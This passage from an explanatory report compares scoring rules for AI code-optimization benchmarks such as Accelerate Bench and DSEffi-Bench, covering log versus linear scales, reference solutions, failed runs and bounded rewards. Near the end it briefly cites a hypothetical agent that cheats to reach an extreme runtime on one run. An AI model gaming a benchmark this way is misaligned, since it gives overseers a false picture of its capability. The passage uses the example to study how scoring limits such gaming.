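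The two scales ranked the 16 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.994, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Only two of the 120 pairs of models changed order. GPT-5.4-mini led GPT-5.4 by 83.7% to 83.3% on the linear scale but trailed it by 71.6% to 71.7% on the log scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, which were 0.9 percentage points apart on the linear scale, also swapped.

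Gong and colleagues also tried scoring each solution by its rank in the pool, which ignores how much faster one solution is than the next. Compared with the log scale, this changed the order of eight pairs, with a correlation of 0.961. This was a larger change than the choice of scale had made.

The ranking is probably stable partly because each model's average covers between 171 and 669 solved problems, so no single program can move it far. Another likely reason is that the fastest solution in the pool defines the top of the scale, so no score can exceed 1. This rules out the very high log scores that put agent B ahead of agent A.

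The choice of scale didn't change which model wrote the fastest code, but it did change the gaps between scores. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, trailed the human expert by 7.4 percentage points on the linear scale and 13.0 on the log scale, so the linear scale makes models look much closer to experts.

### Accelerate Bench: one task decides the leader

The scale matters more in Accelerate Bench, which has only 32 tasks and no upper limit on speedups. Liu and colleagues report results for two versions separately because the task instructions, graders and machines changed between versions. Their comparison of scoring rules uses version 1.0, with 12 agents and one scored run per agent on each task.

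The comparison uses seven rules to score the same results. One is the runtime saving, which is the benchmark's normal score. Another is the base-2 logarithm of the speedup, which adds 1 for every doubling. The other five are logarithms capped at a speedup of 2×, 4×, 8×, 16× or 32×, which earns the full score of 1. The table shows the score each rule gives for three speedups, and the share of all agents' total score that comes from two of the tasks.

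| Scoring rule | 2× | 4× | 8× | Share from two tasks | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime saving | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 22.1% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Logarithm, capped at 2× | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.7% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Logarithm, capped at 4× | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 22.7% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Logarithm, capped at 8× | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 29.4% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Logarithm, capped at 16× | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 34.4% | GPT-6 Astra |
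| Logarithm, capped at 32× | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 36.9% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Logarithm, no cap | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 38.4% | Hy4-Preview |

The two tasks are a solver for a large system of equations, based on a supercomputing test called HPCG, and a program that generates text with a language model. They are 6% of the tasks, but agents achieved much larger speedups on them than on most others. On the HPCG task, 11 of the 12 agents saved at least 92% of the runtime. A saving can't exceed 100%, so on the linear scale no task can contribute more than 1/32 to an agent's average. The logarithmic scale has no such limit, and the two tasks' share of the total rises to 38.4%.

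An uncapped logarithmic scale also changes which model ranks first. GPT-6 Astra saved more of the runtime on average (40.3%, against 36.5% for Hy4-Preview), but Hy4-Preview had the higher geometric mean speedup (2.13×, against 2.11×).

Liu and colleagues' results for each task show where the change comes from. With savings rounded to whole percentages, GPT-6 Astra saved more on 14 tasks, Hy4-Preview saved more on 13, and the two tied on 5. On many of the tasks Hy4-Preview won, both agents made the program several times as fast. When a program is already that much faster, speeding it up further adds little to the percentage saved but adds a lot to the logarithm of the speedup.

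The HPCG task is the most extreme case. GPT-6 Astra saved 97% of the runtime and Hy4-Preview saved 99%. That difference changes the average saving over 32 tasks by only 0.06 percentage points. On the log scale, the gap between their speedups, about 33× and at least 67×, counts about as much as doubling the speed of an unoptimized program.

Hy4-Preview's lead on the log scale totals less than one doubling across 32 tasks. Its advantage on the HPCG task alone is larger than that, so without this task GPT-6 Astra would lead on both scales.

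A complete failure on such a task is just as influential. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost the same average saving, 19.0% and 19.1%, but their geometric means were 1.34× and 1.44×. Kimi K3's program for the HPCG task was incorrect, so it counted as 1×, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's was about 50 times as fast as the original.

The results don't show which of the two leading agents is better on either scale. GPT-6 Astra ran only once on each task. Hy4-Preview ran three times, and its average saving ranged from 32.7% in its worst round to 40.2% in its best, which is almost as high as GPT-6 Astra's average.

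### How a reference solution changes task weights

Large speedups count for so much in that comparison because the log scores are not divided by the score of a reference solution. If a benchmark does divide them, a solution that matches the reference scores 1 on every task, whether the reference speedup is 100× or 1.1×. The 100× task then no longer dominates the average, but small gains on the 1.1× task count for a great deal.

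Suppose an agent cuts the starting runtime by 10%. With a linear score, this earns 0.10 if the reference is 100 times as fast as the starting solution and 1.10 if the reference is 1.1 times as fast, an 11-fold difference. With a log score, the same cut earns 0.02 in the first case and 1.11 in the second, a 48-fold difference. The log score therefore gives even less weight to a small initial speedup when the reference is much faster than the starting solution.

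Accelerate Bench has no expert reference solutions, so Liu and colleagues tried using the best correct speedup that any of the 12 agents had achieved on each task as the reference. The next table shows the effect on six agents, again for version 1.0. For the last column, they divided each agent's speedup on each task by the best one and took the harmonic mean of these ratios.

| Agent | Mean saving | Mean linear score | Mean log score | Harmonic mean of ratios to the best |
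|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.3% | 0.713 | 0.673 | 0.790 |
| Hy4-Preview | 36.5% | 0.629 | 0.604 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.9% | 0.502 | 0.462 | 0.580 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27.3% | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.560 |
| Kimi K3 | 19.0% | 0.329 | 0.276 | 0.211 |
| Hy3 | 9.8% | 0.155 | 0.123 | 0.394 |

When scores are measured against a reference, GPT-6 Astra leads by 7 percentage points on the log scale. Each task can then contribute at most 1/32 to the average, so the HPCG task can no longer decide the outcome.

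Adding the reference changed the ranking more than taking the logarithm did. Among the 66 pairs formed by the 12 agents, switching from the mean saving to the linear score with a reference reversed the order of at least five, while switching from that linear score to the log score reversed only one, between two agents whose linear scores differed by 0.001.

GLM-5.3-Flash saved less than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on average, but it ranks higher when savings are scored against a reference. On ICON, a climate model, no agent saved more than about 2.1% of the runtime, so GLM-5.3-Flash's 2% saving earns nearly the maximum score and adds 2 to 3 percentage points to its average. A 99% saving on the HPCG task adds about 3 points.

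A 2% gain on ICON could be mostly chance. When Liu and colleagues timed programs that nobody had changed, the results differed from the original runtime by up to 2%. On another task, Fluidity, the best speedup was 1.002×, well within that error. A full score there may only mean that the agent's program happened to run fast when it was timed. A benchmark that uses an expert's reference solution has the same problem if the expert barely improved on the starting solution. Taking logarithms makes almost no difference over such a short range.

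The harmonic mean of ratios has the opposite problem. The best speedup on the HPCG program was 89×, so an agent that leaves the program unimproved has a ratio of 1/89. The harmonic mean averages reciprocals, so this task adds 89 to the agent's total, while a task on which the agent matched the best speedup adds 1. HPCG accounts for more than half of Kimi K3's total and puts Kimi K3 last, behind Hy3, which saved only half as much on average. Liu and colleagues note that SWE-fficiency, another code optimization benchmark, takes a harmonic mean of ratios to expert solutions. Any benchmark that does this can have the same problem if its experts' speedups vary widely.

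The geometric mean is the only one of these measures that ranks agents the same way regardless of the shared reference. Dividing every agent's speedup on a task by the same number divides all their geometric means by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. This holds for ratios to the reference but not for normalized log scores, which divide the logarithm of the speedup by the logarithm of the reference's speedup and so give each task a different weight.

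### Failed runs and the newer results

Version 1.1 of Accelerate Bench also has different leaders by mean runtime saving and by geometric mean speedup. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4% of the runtime on average and Claude Opus 5.5 saved 59.4%, but Opus had the higher geometric mean speedup, at 3.94× compared with 3.83× for Sonnet.

Sonnet and Opus differ in much the same way as agents A and B. Sonnet made all 32 programs at least 1.25 times as fast. Opus did so for 84% of them, but it reached a 10× speedup on five programs, compared with four for Sonnet. Three of Opus's failures were runs that its provider's safety system stopped after flagging them as cybersecurity or biology work. Liu and colleagues score these runs as zero savings and a 1× speedup.

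How a benchmark treats failures can matter as much as the scale it uses. Leaving out the three stopped runs would raise Opus's geometric mean from 3.94× to about 4.5× and its mean saving to 65.6%, which is still below Sonnet's 67.4% over all tasks.

Some benchmarks always leave failures out of the speed score. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a set of 722 small programs to optimize, takes the geometric mean over solved tasks only and reports the success rate separately. An agent that solves only the tasks with easy speedups therefore gets a better speed score than one that also solves the hard ones. To avoid this problem when testing whether a change to an agent's setup helps, the paper compares speeds only on tasks that the agent solved both with and without the change.

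Budanaz and colleagues also measured how much chance affects the result. One model worked on the same text-search program 20 times, and its speedups ranged from 0.51× to 100×. Replacing the worst of these runs with the best would raise a geometric mean over 40 tasks by 14%. They estimate that with one run on each of 40 tasks, they can reliably detect only speed differences of at least about 1.3× to 2×. The geometric means of Opus and Sonnet on Accelerate Bench are only 3% apart.

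### When the ranking changes and when only the gaps do

Version 1.1 of Accelerate Bench covers 16 agents and DSEffi-Bench covers 16 models, so each has 120 pairs to compare. Switching from the mean saving to the geometric mean reverses the order of 12 pairs on Accelerate Bench, while switching from a linear to a log score reverses 2 on DSEffi-Bench. In ten of the 12 pairs, the agents' average savings are less than 5 percentage points apart. The other two pairs are Sonnet and Opus, 8.0 points apart, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3, 6.7 points apart. Kimi K3 rises from seventh place to third.

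If every result lies between the starting solution and the reference, switching to the log scale can overturn a lead only up to the largest possible gap between a result's linear and log scores. For the fine-tuning script, that gap is 0.13. Taking logarithms lowers each agent's average by between 0 and 0.13, so an agent that leads by more than 0.13 on the linear scale will still lead on the log scale. With several tasks, the limit on the lead that can be overturned is the average of the limits for each task.

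Actual reversals tend to involve leads much smaller than the limit. On DSEffi-Bench, the limit for the median problem is 0.31, but both reversed pairs were less than 0.01 apart on the linear scale. A large lead can reverse only if one agent gets most of its credit from results where the two scales differ most, and the other gets most of its credit from results where they agree.

The limit disappears once results pass the reference, because the log score has no ceiling. The ranking is then most likely to depend on the scale when there are few tasks, some speedups are far larger than the rest, and the agents differ in reliability. As models improve, more results will pass the reference, so a benchmark that had the same ranking on both scales at release may later have a different ranking on each.

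Evaluators can check whether the scale changes the leader by computing the linear and logarithmic averages from the same runtimes. If the leader changes, they can leave out one task at a time to see how many tasks the change depends on. In version 1.0 of Accelerate Bench, leaving out the HPCG task is enough to restore the original leader.

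## Whether a score should measure difficulty or benefit

On version 1.0 of Accelerate Bench, GPT-6 Astra saved more runtime than Hy4-Preview, but Hy4-Preview had the higher geometric mean speedup. Which agent did better depends on whether the score should measure how hard a gain was to achieve or how much good it does. Even exact timing would not settle this, because both results come from the same runtimes.

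### The argument from difficulty

One argument for the log scale has two premises:

1. A score should give equal credit for equally hard gains.
2. Cutting a runtime or an excess loss by a given ratio is about equally hard wherever the agent starts.

A score that gives equal credit for equal ratios must be logarithmic. Under such a score, a 2× speedup followed by a 3× speedup earns as much in total as a single 6× speedup, and the only increasing functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm.

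An optimization benchmark exists mainly to measure agents. METR uses its fine-tuning script to find out how well agents do this kind of work, and the seconds they save on it matter little in themselves. An obvious objection to the first premise is that difficult work can be useless, as when an engineer spends a week removing a microsecond that no user will notice. But a hard gain is still good evidence that the agent could improve other programs too.

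Difficulty could mean difficulty for people or for agents. As training time in the NanoGPT speedrun fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, each further 1% reduction took human contestants about the same number of hours, while METR's agents improved less and less for each extra dollar. A benchmark that compares agents with people can reasonably use human hours, but a log score rests on the assumption that equal percentage reductions take equal hours, not on a measurement of those hours.

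The second premise makes that assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. The speedrun supports it over one doubling of speed, but it fails for power laws, Amdahl's law and deliberately crude starting code. Defenders of the log scale can answer that the difficulty of saving a fixed number of seconds usually varies even more. That is a good reason to prefer the log scale to the linear one for measuring difficulty, but it does not show that a log score of 0.5 means half the work.

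### The argument from benefit

The matching argument for the linear scale also has two premises:

1. A score should be proportional to the benefit of the result.
2. The benefit is proportional to the time or loss removed.

The benefit of a faster program depends on how often people run it, which a benchmark cannot measure. This might be an objection to the first premise when scores are averaged across tasks, but not within one task. If a program runs a thousand times a day instead of once, every saving is a thousand times as valuable, including the reference solution's, so the factor cancels in the normalized score. An average of normalized scores across tasks, however, treats the reference solution's full saving as equally valuable on every task, whether the program runs once a year or every second.

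One objection to measuring benefit is that many test programs have no users, so speeding them up benefits nobody. Defenders of the linear scale can treat each task as a sample of real work, because an agent that halves the runtime of a test program could probably do the same for similar programs that people use. Measuring benefit then makes sense, but the score depends on how people use those other programs.

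### The same speedup has several benefits

Suppose an engineer halves a program's runtime three times, from 8 seconds to 4, then 2, then 1.

| Change in runtime | Time saved per run | Extra runs per hour | Doublings of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s to 4 s | 4 s | 450 | 1 |
| 4 s to 2 s | 2 s | 900 | 1 |
| 2 s to 1 s | 1 s | 1,800 | 1 |

The halving from 8 seconds to 4 accounts for 57% of the total time saved but only 14% of the extra runs. For the halving from 2 seconds to 1, the percentages are reversed. On the log scale, each of the three halvings accounts for a third of the total.

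Time saved is the right measure for a *fixed workload*, where the number of runs stays the same however fast the program gets. A company that processes 10,000 invoices every night, one per run, saves 11.1 hours of machine time a night from the first halving of runtime, 5.6 from the next and 2.8 from the last. If it rents the machine by the hour, the money it saves is proportional to the hours saved. A linear score on runtime therefore fits a fixed workload exactly.

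The number of extra runs is the right measure for a fixed time budget if every run is equally valuable. For example, a laboratory might have a cluster for one weekend and want to screen as many candidate molecules as it can. Halving the runtime from 2 seconds to 1 is then worth four times as much as halving it from 8 to 4, but a linear score on runtime gives it a quarter as much credit. A linear score on runs per hour would give it four times as much.

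With a fixed time budget, later runs are often worth less than earlier ones. A researcher who has tried 900 combinations of training settings has probably already found most of the improvement. If the second run is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total value of n runs grows approximately as ln n. Each doubling of the program's speed, whether from 450 runs to 900 or from 900 to 1,800, then adds about 0.69 times the value of the first run, so a log score measures benefit correctly in this case.

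The benefit of training a language model faster can also grow with the logarithm of the speedup. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of many benchmarks in which a general index of model capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. A developer who makes the training program twice as fast can do twice as much training on the same budget, so each doubling of speed should raise the index by about the same amount. This is a reason to use a log scale that does not depend on difficulty.

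Other uses match none of the three columns. If the program must answer within 3 seconds to be useful, the halving from 4 seconds to 2 brings the entire benefit. In a contest won by the fastest program, only the order of the results matters, and that order is the same on every scale.

### A nightly report: where a log score overstates progress

An agent might rewrite a program that produces one report every night, cutting its runtime from an hour to a minute, and later cut it again to a second. Each rewrite makes the program 60 times as fast, so each earns the same credit on a log scale.

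Over a year, the first rewrite saves 359 hours and the second saves 6. If the one-second version is the reference solution, the one-minute version scores 0.50 on the log scale and 0.98 on the linear scale. The linear score matches the benefit to the company, which has already gained 98% of the time it could save. The log scale gives the second rewrite about 30 times as much credit as its time savings justify.

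The second rewrite may well have been as hard as the first, so someone testing the agent's skill could fairly give it half the credit. But a manager deciding whether to pay for it should look at the 6 hours.

### How people misjudge savings from miles per gallon

Even when people know they want to save time or fuel, a ratio can mislead them about how much they save. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll showed this in 2008 with three experiments about cars. Americans usually state fuel efficiency in miles per gallon (MPG), which is like stating a program's speed in runs per hour. Over a fixed distance, fuel use is proportional to gallons per mile, which is like seconds per run.

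In the first experiment, 77 college students ranked five car replacements by their benefit to the environment, assuming the owner drives 10,000 miles a year. The table compares the true order with the orders by MPG ratio (the order on a log scale) and by MPG gained.

| Replacement | Gallons saved per 10,000 miles | Rank by gallons saved | Rank by ratio | Rank by MPG gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
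| 18 to 28 MPG | 198.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 to 20 MPG | 125.0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 34 to 50 MPG | 94.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 22 to 24 MPG | 37.9 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 42 to 48 MPG | 29.8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Sixty percent of the students ranked the replacements by MPG gained, 10% by ratio, and 1% by fuel saved. Of the 10 possible comparisons between replacements, ranking by MPG gained gets 4 wrong and ranking by ratio gets 2 wrong. A log scale is therefore better than the intuitive answer, but it still doesn't correctly rank the replacements by fuel saved.

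In the second experiment, 74 participants said how much they would pay for more efficient versions of a $20,000 car that gets 15 MPG. The gain in MPG best fitted the prices given by 62% of them, compared with 18% for the MPG ratio and 15% for actual savings. On average, participants offered too little for cars that get 19 or 25 MPG and too much for one that gets 55.

Larrick and Soll's third study tested whether a different unit would help. They asked 171 people aged 18 to 75 to choose a plan for a town with 100 cars that get 15 MPG and 100 that get 34, each driven 10,000 miles a year. One plan raises the inefficient cars to 19 MPG, which saves 14,035 gallons a year. The other raises the efficient cars to 44 MPG, which saves 6,684. When people saw only MPG, 25% chose the plan that saves more fuel. When they also saw gallons per 100 miles, 64% did. A log scale would score the worse plan slightly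 higher, because 44/34 is 1.29 and 19/15 is 1.27.

The experiments tested how people think about cars, not how researchers read speedups, but the arithmetic is the same. Improving a program from 2× to 3× its original speed saves 17% of the original runtime, while improving it from 10× to 100× saves only 9%.

Miles per gallon is still better for some questions. Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency* points out that it helps drivers work out whether they can get home without refueling. A tank of fuel is a fixed amount, like the laboratory's weekend on the cluster. The same article reports that US fuel economy labels now give both units, with gallons per mile less prominent.

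### Error rates and the length of a task

The benefit of a lower error rate also depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the agent's code at regular intervals, such as every few hours of human work, and wants the code to be right as often as possible. The benefit to this engineer has a limit because the success rate can't exceed 100%. The other wants to give the agent the longest task it can finish with an acceptable chance of failure.

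Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step wrong with probability ε, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The longest task with a success rate of q then has this many steps:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

An agent that gets 8% of steps wrong can complete a task of about 8 steps half the time. Cutting the error rate to 4%, 2% and 1% raises that length to about 17, 34 and 69 steps. Each halving prevents fewer mistakes than the last (4, 2 and then 1 per 100 steps) but adds more steps to the task (about 9, 17 and then 35). The pattern is almost the same as in the runtime example, with mistakes in place of seconds and task length in place of runs per hour.

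The first engineer's benefit is close to linear in the error rate when the intervals are short, while the second engineer's is proportional to the reciprocal of the error rate. The logarithm lies between them and matches neither. The second engineer's calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never fixes one. Real agents can test their code and fix mistakes, so halving the error rate may more or less than double the length of the tasks they can complete.

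Reliability matters more in some kinds of work than in others. The forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the last fraction of a percent may be what counts for an autopilot's control inputs, while even a low success rate at scientific breakthroughs could be transformative. A log score on the error rate suits the autopilot much better than the scientist, because raising a scientist's success rate from 0% to 10% only cuts the error rate from 100% to 90%.

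The choice of scale can determine whether one developer is catching up with another. Suppose two developers start with an error rate of 16%, and one halves it every year and the other every two years. The difference in accuracy rises to 4 percentage points after two years, then falls below 1 point after eight. Measured in halvings of the error rate, the gap grows from one after two years to four after eight.

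Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a metric has an upper limit and never gets worse with more compute, the gap eventually closes between a developer whose compute grows quickly and one whose compute grows more slowly. Without an upper limit, the gap usually persists unless the metric grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

A linear score on runtime has an upper limit, so under the same assumptions the gap between two agents' scores must eventually close, even if one agent's programs stay twice as fast as the other's. Anyone who sees the gap shrink has to check whether the agents are becoming more alike or just approaching the limit.

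### Exact answers: where a linear score hides progress

A small reduction in loss can bring a large practical change when an answer is useful only if every part of it is right. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model of this. If a correct answer needs T tokens and the excess loss per token is L, the probability of getting the whole answer right is approximately:

accuracy = e^(−LT)

The formula treats the tokens as independent and does not account for correct answers that are worded differently. The table applies it to 100-token answers, with an excess loss of 0.00625 as the reference.

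| Excess loss per token | Answers completely right | Linear score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (starting solution) | 0.005% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0.025 | 8% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.0125 | 29% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 0.00625 (reference solution) | 54% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first halving of the excess loss accounts for more than half of the linear score but leaves the model almost useless, while the last halving raises accuracy by 25 percentage points and adds only 0.07 to the score. A user who saw only the linear score would think the model with 8% accuracy was 80% of the way to the reference. The log score reflects the practical change more closely, although it also overweights the early halvings.

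This does not continue forever. Three more halvings of the loss would add about 20, 12 and 7 percentage points. Once most answers are right, the error rate is roughly L × T, and a linear score on the loss tracks the share of correct answers well. By then, progress on either scale takes a lot of compute. Fogelson and colleagues use the scaling law from the Chinchilla study to estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much training compute.

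Accuracy can hide differences in the same way if the test is too easy. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) tests two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, one about ten times the size of the other, on multiplying pairs of numbers. Their accuracies look similar on numbers up to 20 or up to 50, but the smaller model makes its first mistake just above 22 and the larger one just above 42. Only the larger model would suit someone who needs every product up to 40 × 40 to be right.

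### Whether lower loss brings greater ability

The formula above closely relates loss to accuracy, but real models follow it only under some conditions. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), earlier research found that loss after *pretraining*, the first stage in which a model learns to predict a large amount of text, corresponds to ability as long as the training data stay the same. This held across changes in model size, architecture and the method of splitting text into tokens.

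*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a useful test of the link between loss and benchmark accuracy. The researchers chose training methods by loss alone and looked at question-answering benchmarks only at the end of the project. Their best ensemble beat their best model without added regularization by more than 9% on average across three benchmarks. With regularization, larger models had lower loss and higher accuracy, and the gains in each shrank as the models grew.

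Lower loss does not always bring better performance on practical tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend predicted from loss in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could reverse the trend. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), which covers models trained on recordings of brain activity, one model's loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 over 20 further passes through the data, but its score on practical tasks also fell, from 59.05% to 57.07%. Linear and log scores based on loss would both show an improvement in this case.

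The largest current dispute is about frontier language models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers should use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that, on OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A fall in loss of only 23% has therefore accompanied an enormous change in what the models can do.

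Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but a flawed basis for limits on development.

Anthropic's figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, show how much loss can miss. The last column gives a general index of capability.

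| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but a lower index than o1 or o3. Taking the logarithm of the loss can't fix this mismatch, because it leaves the order of the losses unchanged. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among publicly downloadable reasoning models, capability at a constant pretraining loss has risen about 52% as fast as frontier capability (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

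In an optimization task, loss is a reasonable stand-in for ability if every agent has to use the same training data. If agents can choose their own data or add other kinds of training, the designers should also test the finished models on practical tasks.

### What measurement theory allows

Researchers in psychology argued over similar questions long before anyone scored AI agents. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted measurements into four types:

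- A *nominal* scale only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts.
- An *ordinal* scale puts them in order, like the hardness of minerals.
- An *interval* scale also has equal steps, like degrees Celsius.
- A *ratio* scale has equal steps and a true zero, like length.

Runtime is measured on a ratio scale, so 200 seconds is twice as long as 100. Stevens considers logarithms proper only for ratio scales. On a scale with an arbitrary zero, ratios change with the unit. For example, a fall from 20 to 10 degrees Celsius looks like a halving, but the same fall in Fahrenheit is from 68 to 50. The case for taking the logarithm of excess loss is weaker than for runtime, because the zero of excess loss is an estimate of the lowest achievable loss.

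Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, seem to contradict this when they say that Stevens's system does not permit logarithms of ratio data, but they use "permit" only for changes that preserve ratios. Ratios between log times are not meaningful, because switching from seconds to minutes subtracts a constant from every log value. Equal differences between log times are still meaningful, because they correspond to equal ratios of time.

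Stevens's system therefore allows a researcher to average either seconds or their logarithms, but it does not show which average measures progress. Treating equal steps in seconds, or in log seconds, as equal steps of progress requires evidence about difficulty or benefit. Without that evidence, runtime is only an ordinal measure of progress, so a researcher can tell which program is better but not by how much. Stevens warned that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal, though he accepted that they are often useful in practice.

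Velleman and Wilkinson argue that the type of scale depends on the question. In their example, organizers of a reception numbered raffle tickets in the order guests arrived, and number 126 won. A guest checking a ticket needed the number only as a label, but someone estimating the size of the crowd could use it as a count. They also cite an older example, much closer to program speed, in which the duration and velocity of a process are both valid scales but their averages can lead to different conclusions.

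The same problem affects claims about the pace of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, seven times as fast. Whether progress in ability also became seven times as fast depends on whether each 0.01 of loss brings the same gain in ability, and the loss data alone can't show that.

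### Scores without natural units

A runtime in seconds has a clear meaning on its own, but *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) points out that many benchmark scores do not. A typical benchmark score is the fraction of a mixed set of tasks that a model completes. By choosing the tasks, designers also determine, often unintentionally, how much a given improvement in ability moves the score.

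Lizka's example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model whose score rises by 20 percentage points has solved 60 more of them. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned a single technique that solves 60 similar problems, and the score doesn't show which. Lizka thinks such scores are good for roughly ranking models and tracking milestones, but not for judging whether progress is speeding up.

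Lizka trusts measures with more natural units, such as an agent's profits, how much faster people work with AI help, or the length of task a model can complete. The post is informal, and its author claims no background in benchmarking or statistics. Its central point is sound, but natural units don't remove the need to choose a scale. For example, someone judging an agent's skill may care more about each doubling of its profit than about each extra dollar.

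Optimization benchmarks measure natural units such as seconds, but dividing by the reference solution's gain turns them into fractions, and averaging combines fractions from unrelated tasks. On a benchmark with 30 tasks, an agent that learns one trick could go from 0 to 1 on six similar tasks and raise its average by 0.20. Another agent could raise its average by the same amount through small improvements on all 30. Scoring on a logarithmic scale would not distinguish these agents, but a table of raw runtimes for each task would. The table would also let a reader with a fixed workload calculate the seconds saved and a reader with a fixed time budget calculate the extra runs.

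## Caps, thresholds and human effort as alternatives to a plain logarithm

Benchmarks usually need a single number to rank agents, even when they publish every raw runtime. With a plain logarithm, one extreme speedup can determine the average, and equal ratios get equal scores although they often take unequal work. Some designers cap the logarithm, and others replace the score with a pass mark. METR has proposed measuring a result by the human work needed to match it.

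### Three maps into a bounded reward

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning tasks and converts every raw metric into a reward between 0 and 1. The first step computes a progress value u, which is 0 for a simple starting solution and 1 for a strong reference solution. The second step compresses it:

reward = R₀ + (1 − R₀) · u/(1 + u)

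R₀ is the reward for the starting solution, usually 0. When R₀ is 0, the reference solution gets 0.5, a result with u = 3 gets 0.75, and any result with finite u gets less than 1.

The formula for u depends on the kind of metric. In the table, x is the linear score, d is the distance between a result and the best possible value, and d₀ and d_ref are that distance for the starting and reference solutions.

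| Kind of metric | Examples | Progress value u |
|---|---|---|
| Any value, positive or negative | Log likelihood | x |
| Positive, with no upper limit | Throughput, speedup | log₂(1 + x) |
| Known best value | Accuracy, error, latency | ln(d₀/d) / ln(d₀/d_ref) |

The last formula is the log score with the best possible value as its floor. Bespoke Labs lists latency, or runtime, under this formula but speedup under the one above it, so the same program can get two different rewards.

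The script starts at 272 seconds, the reference takes 94 and the result takes 47. If latency is the metric, u is ln(272/47) / ln(272/94), or 1.65, and the reward, u/(1 + u), is 0.62. If speedup is the metric, the start is 1×, the reference 2.89× and the result 5.79×. The linear score is then 4.79/1.89, or 2.53, so u is log₂(1 + 2.53), or 1.82, and the reward is 0.65.

| Runtime | Linear score | Log score | Reward, latency as metric | Reward, speedup as metric |
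|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 s | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 94 s (reference solution) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 47 s | 1.26 | 1.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 20 s | 1.42 | 2.46 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 2 s | 1.52 | 4.62 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The two rewards are close here because the reference is only 2.89 times as fast as the start. If the reference were 100 times as fast, an agent with a 10× speedup would get 0.33 with latency as the metric and 0.11 with speedup. The function log₂(1 + x) is nearly a straight line when x is small, so the first factor of ten earns little reward under the speedup formula on such a task.

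### How compression can cancel the logarithm

Bespoke Labs says the map for metrics with a known best value gives more credit to the same absolute gain near that value, where progress is usually harder, but this is not true over the whole range. On the script, the latency reward stays within about 0.02 of half the linear score from 272 seconds down to 20. The logarithm raises the credit for seconds saved later, but the compression lowers it by about as much.

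The slope of the reward shows when each effect wins. Let r be the starting runtime divided by the reference runtime, and t the current runtime. One more second saved then earns approximately:

ln r / (t · (ln r + ln(start/t))²)

As t falls, this quantity grows only while ln r + ln(start/t) is greater than 2. For the script, ln r is 1.06, so each second saved adds less than the one before until the runtime reaches about 107 seconds. Saving a second adds 0.0035 at the start and 0.0025 at the reference, and the gain does not return to 0.0035 until the runtime is about 27 seconds. Each second saved adds more than the one before from the start only if ln r is at least 2, which requires a reference at least 7.4 times as fast as the start. A designer who wants later gains to count for more should check this ratio.

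### What the bound prevents and what it hides

A bound limits how much one extreme result can affect the mean score. In an earlier example, an agent cheated to reach a 2-second runtime in one run out of ten and scored 0 in the others. Its mean log score was 0.46, almost as high as the 0.50 of an honest agent that always reached 160 seconds. With the latency reward, the cheating agent averages 0.08 and the honest one 0.33. A bound can also stop a single task from deciding the leader, and the capped logarithms had this effect on Accelerate Bench.

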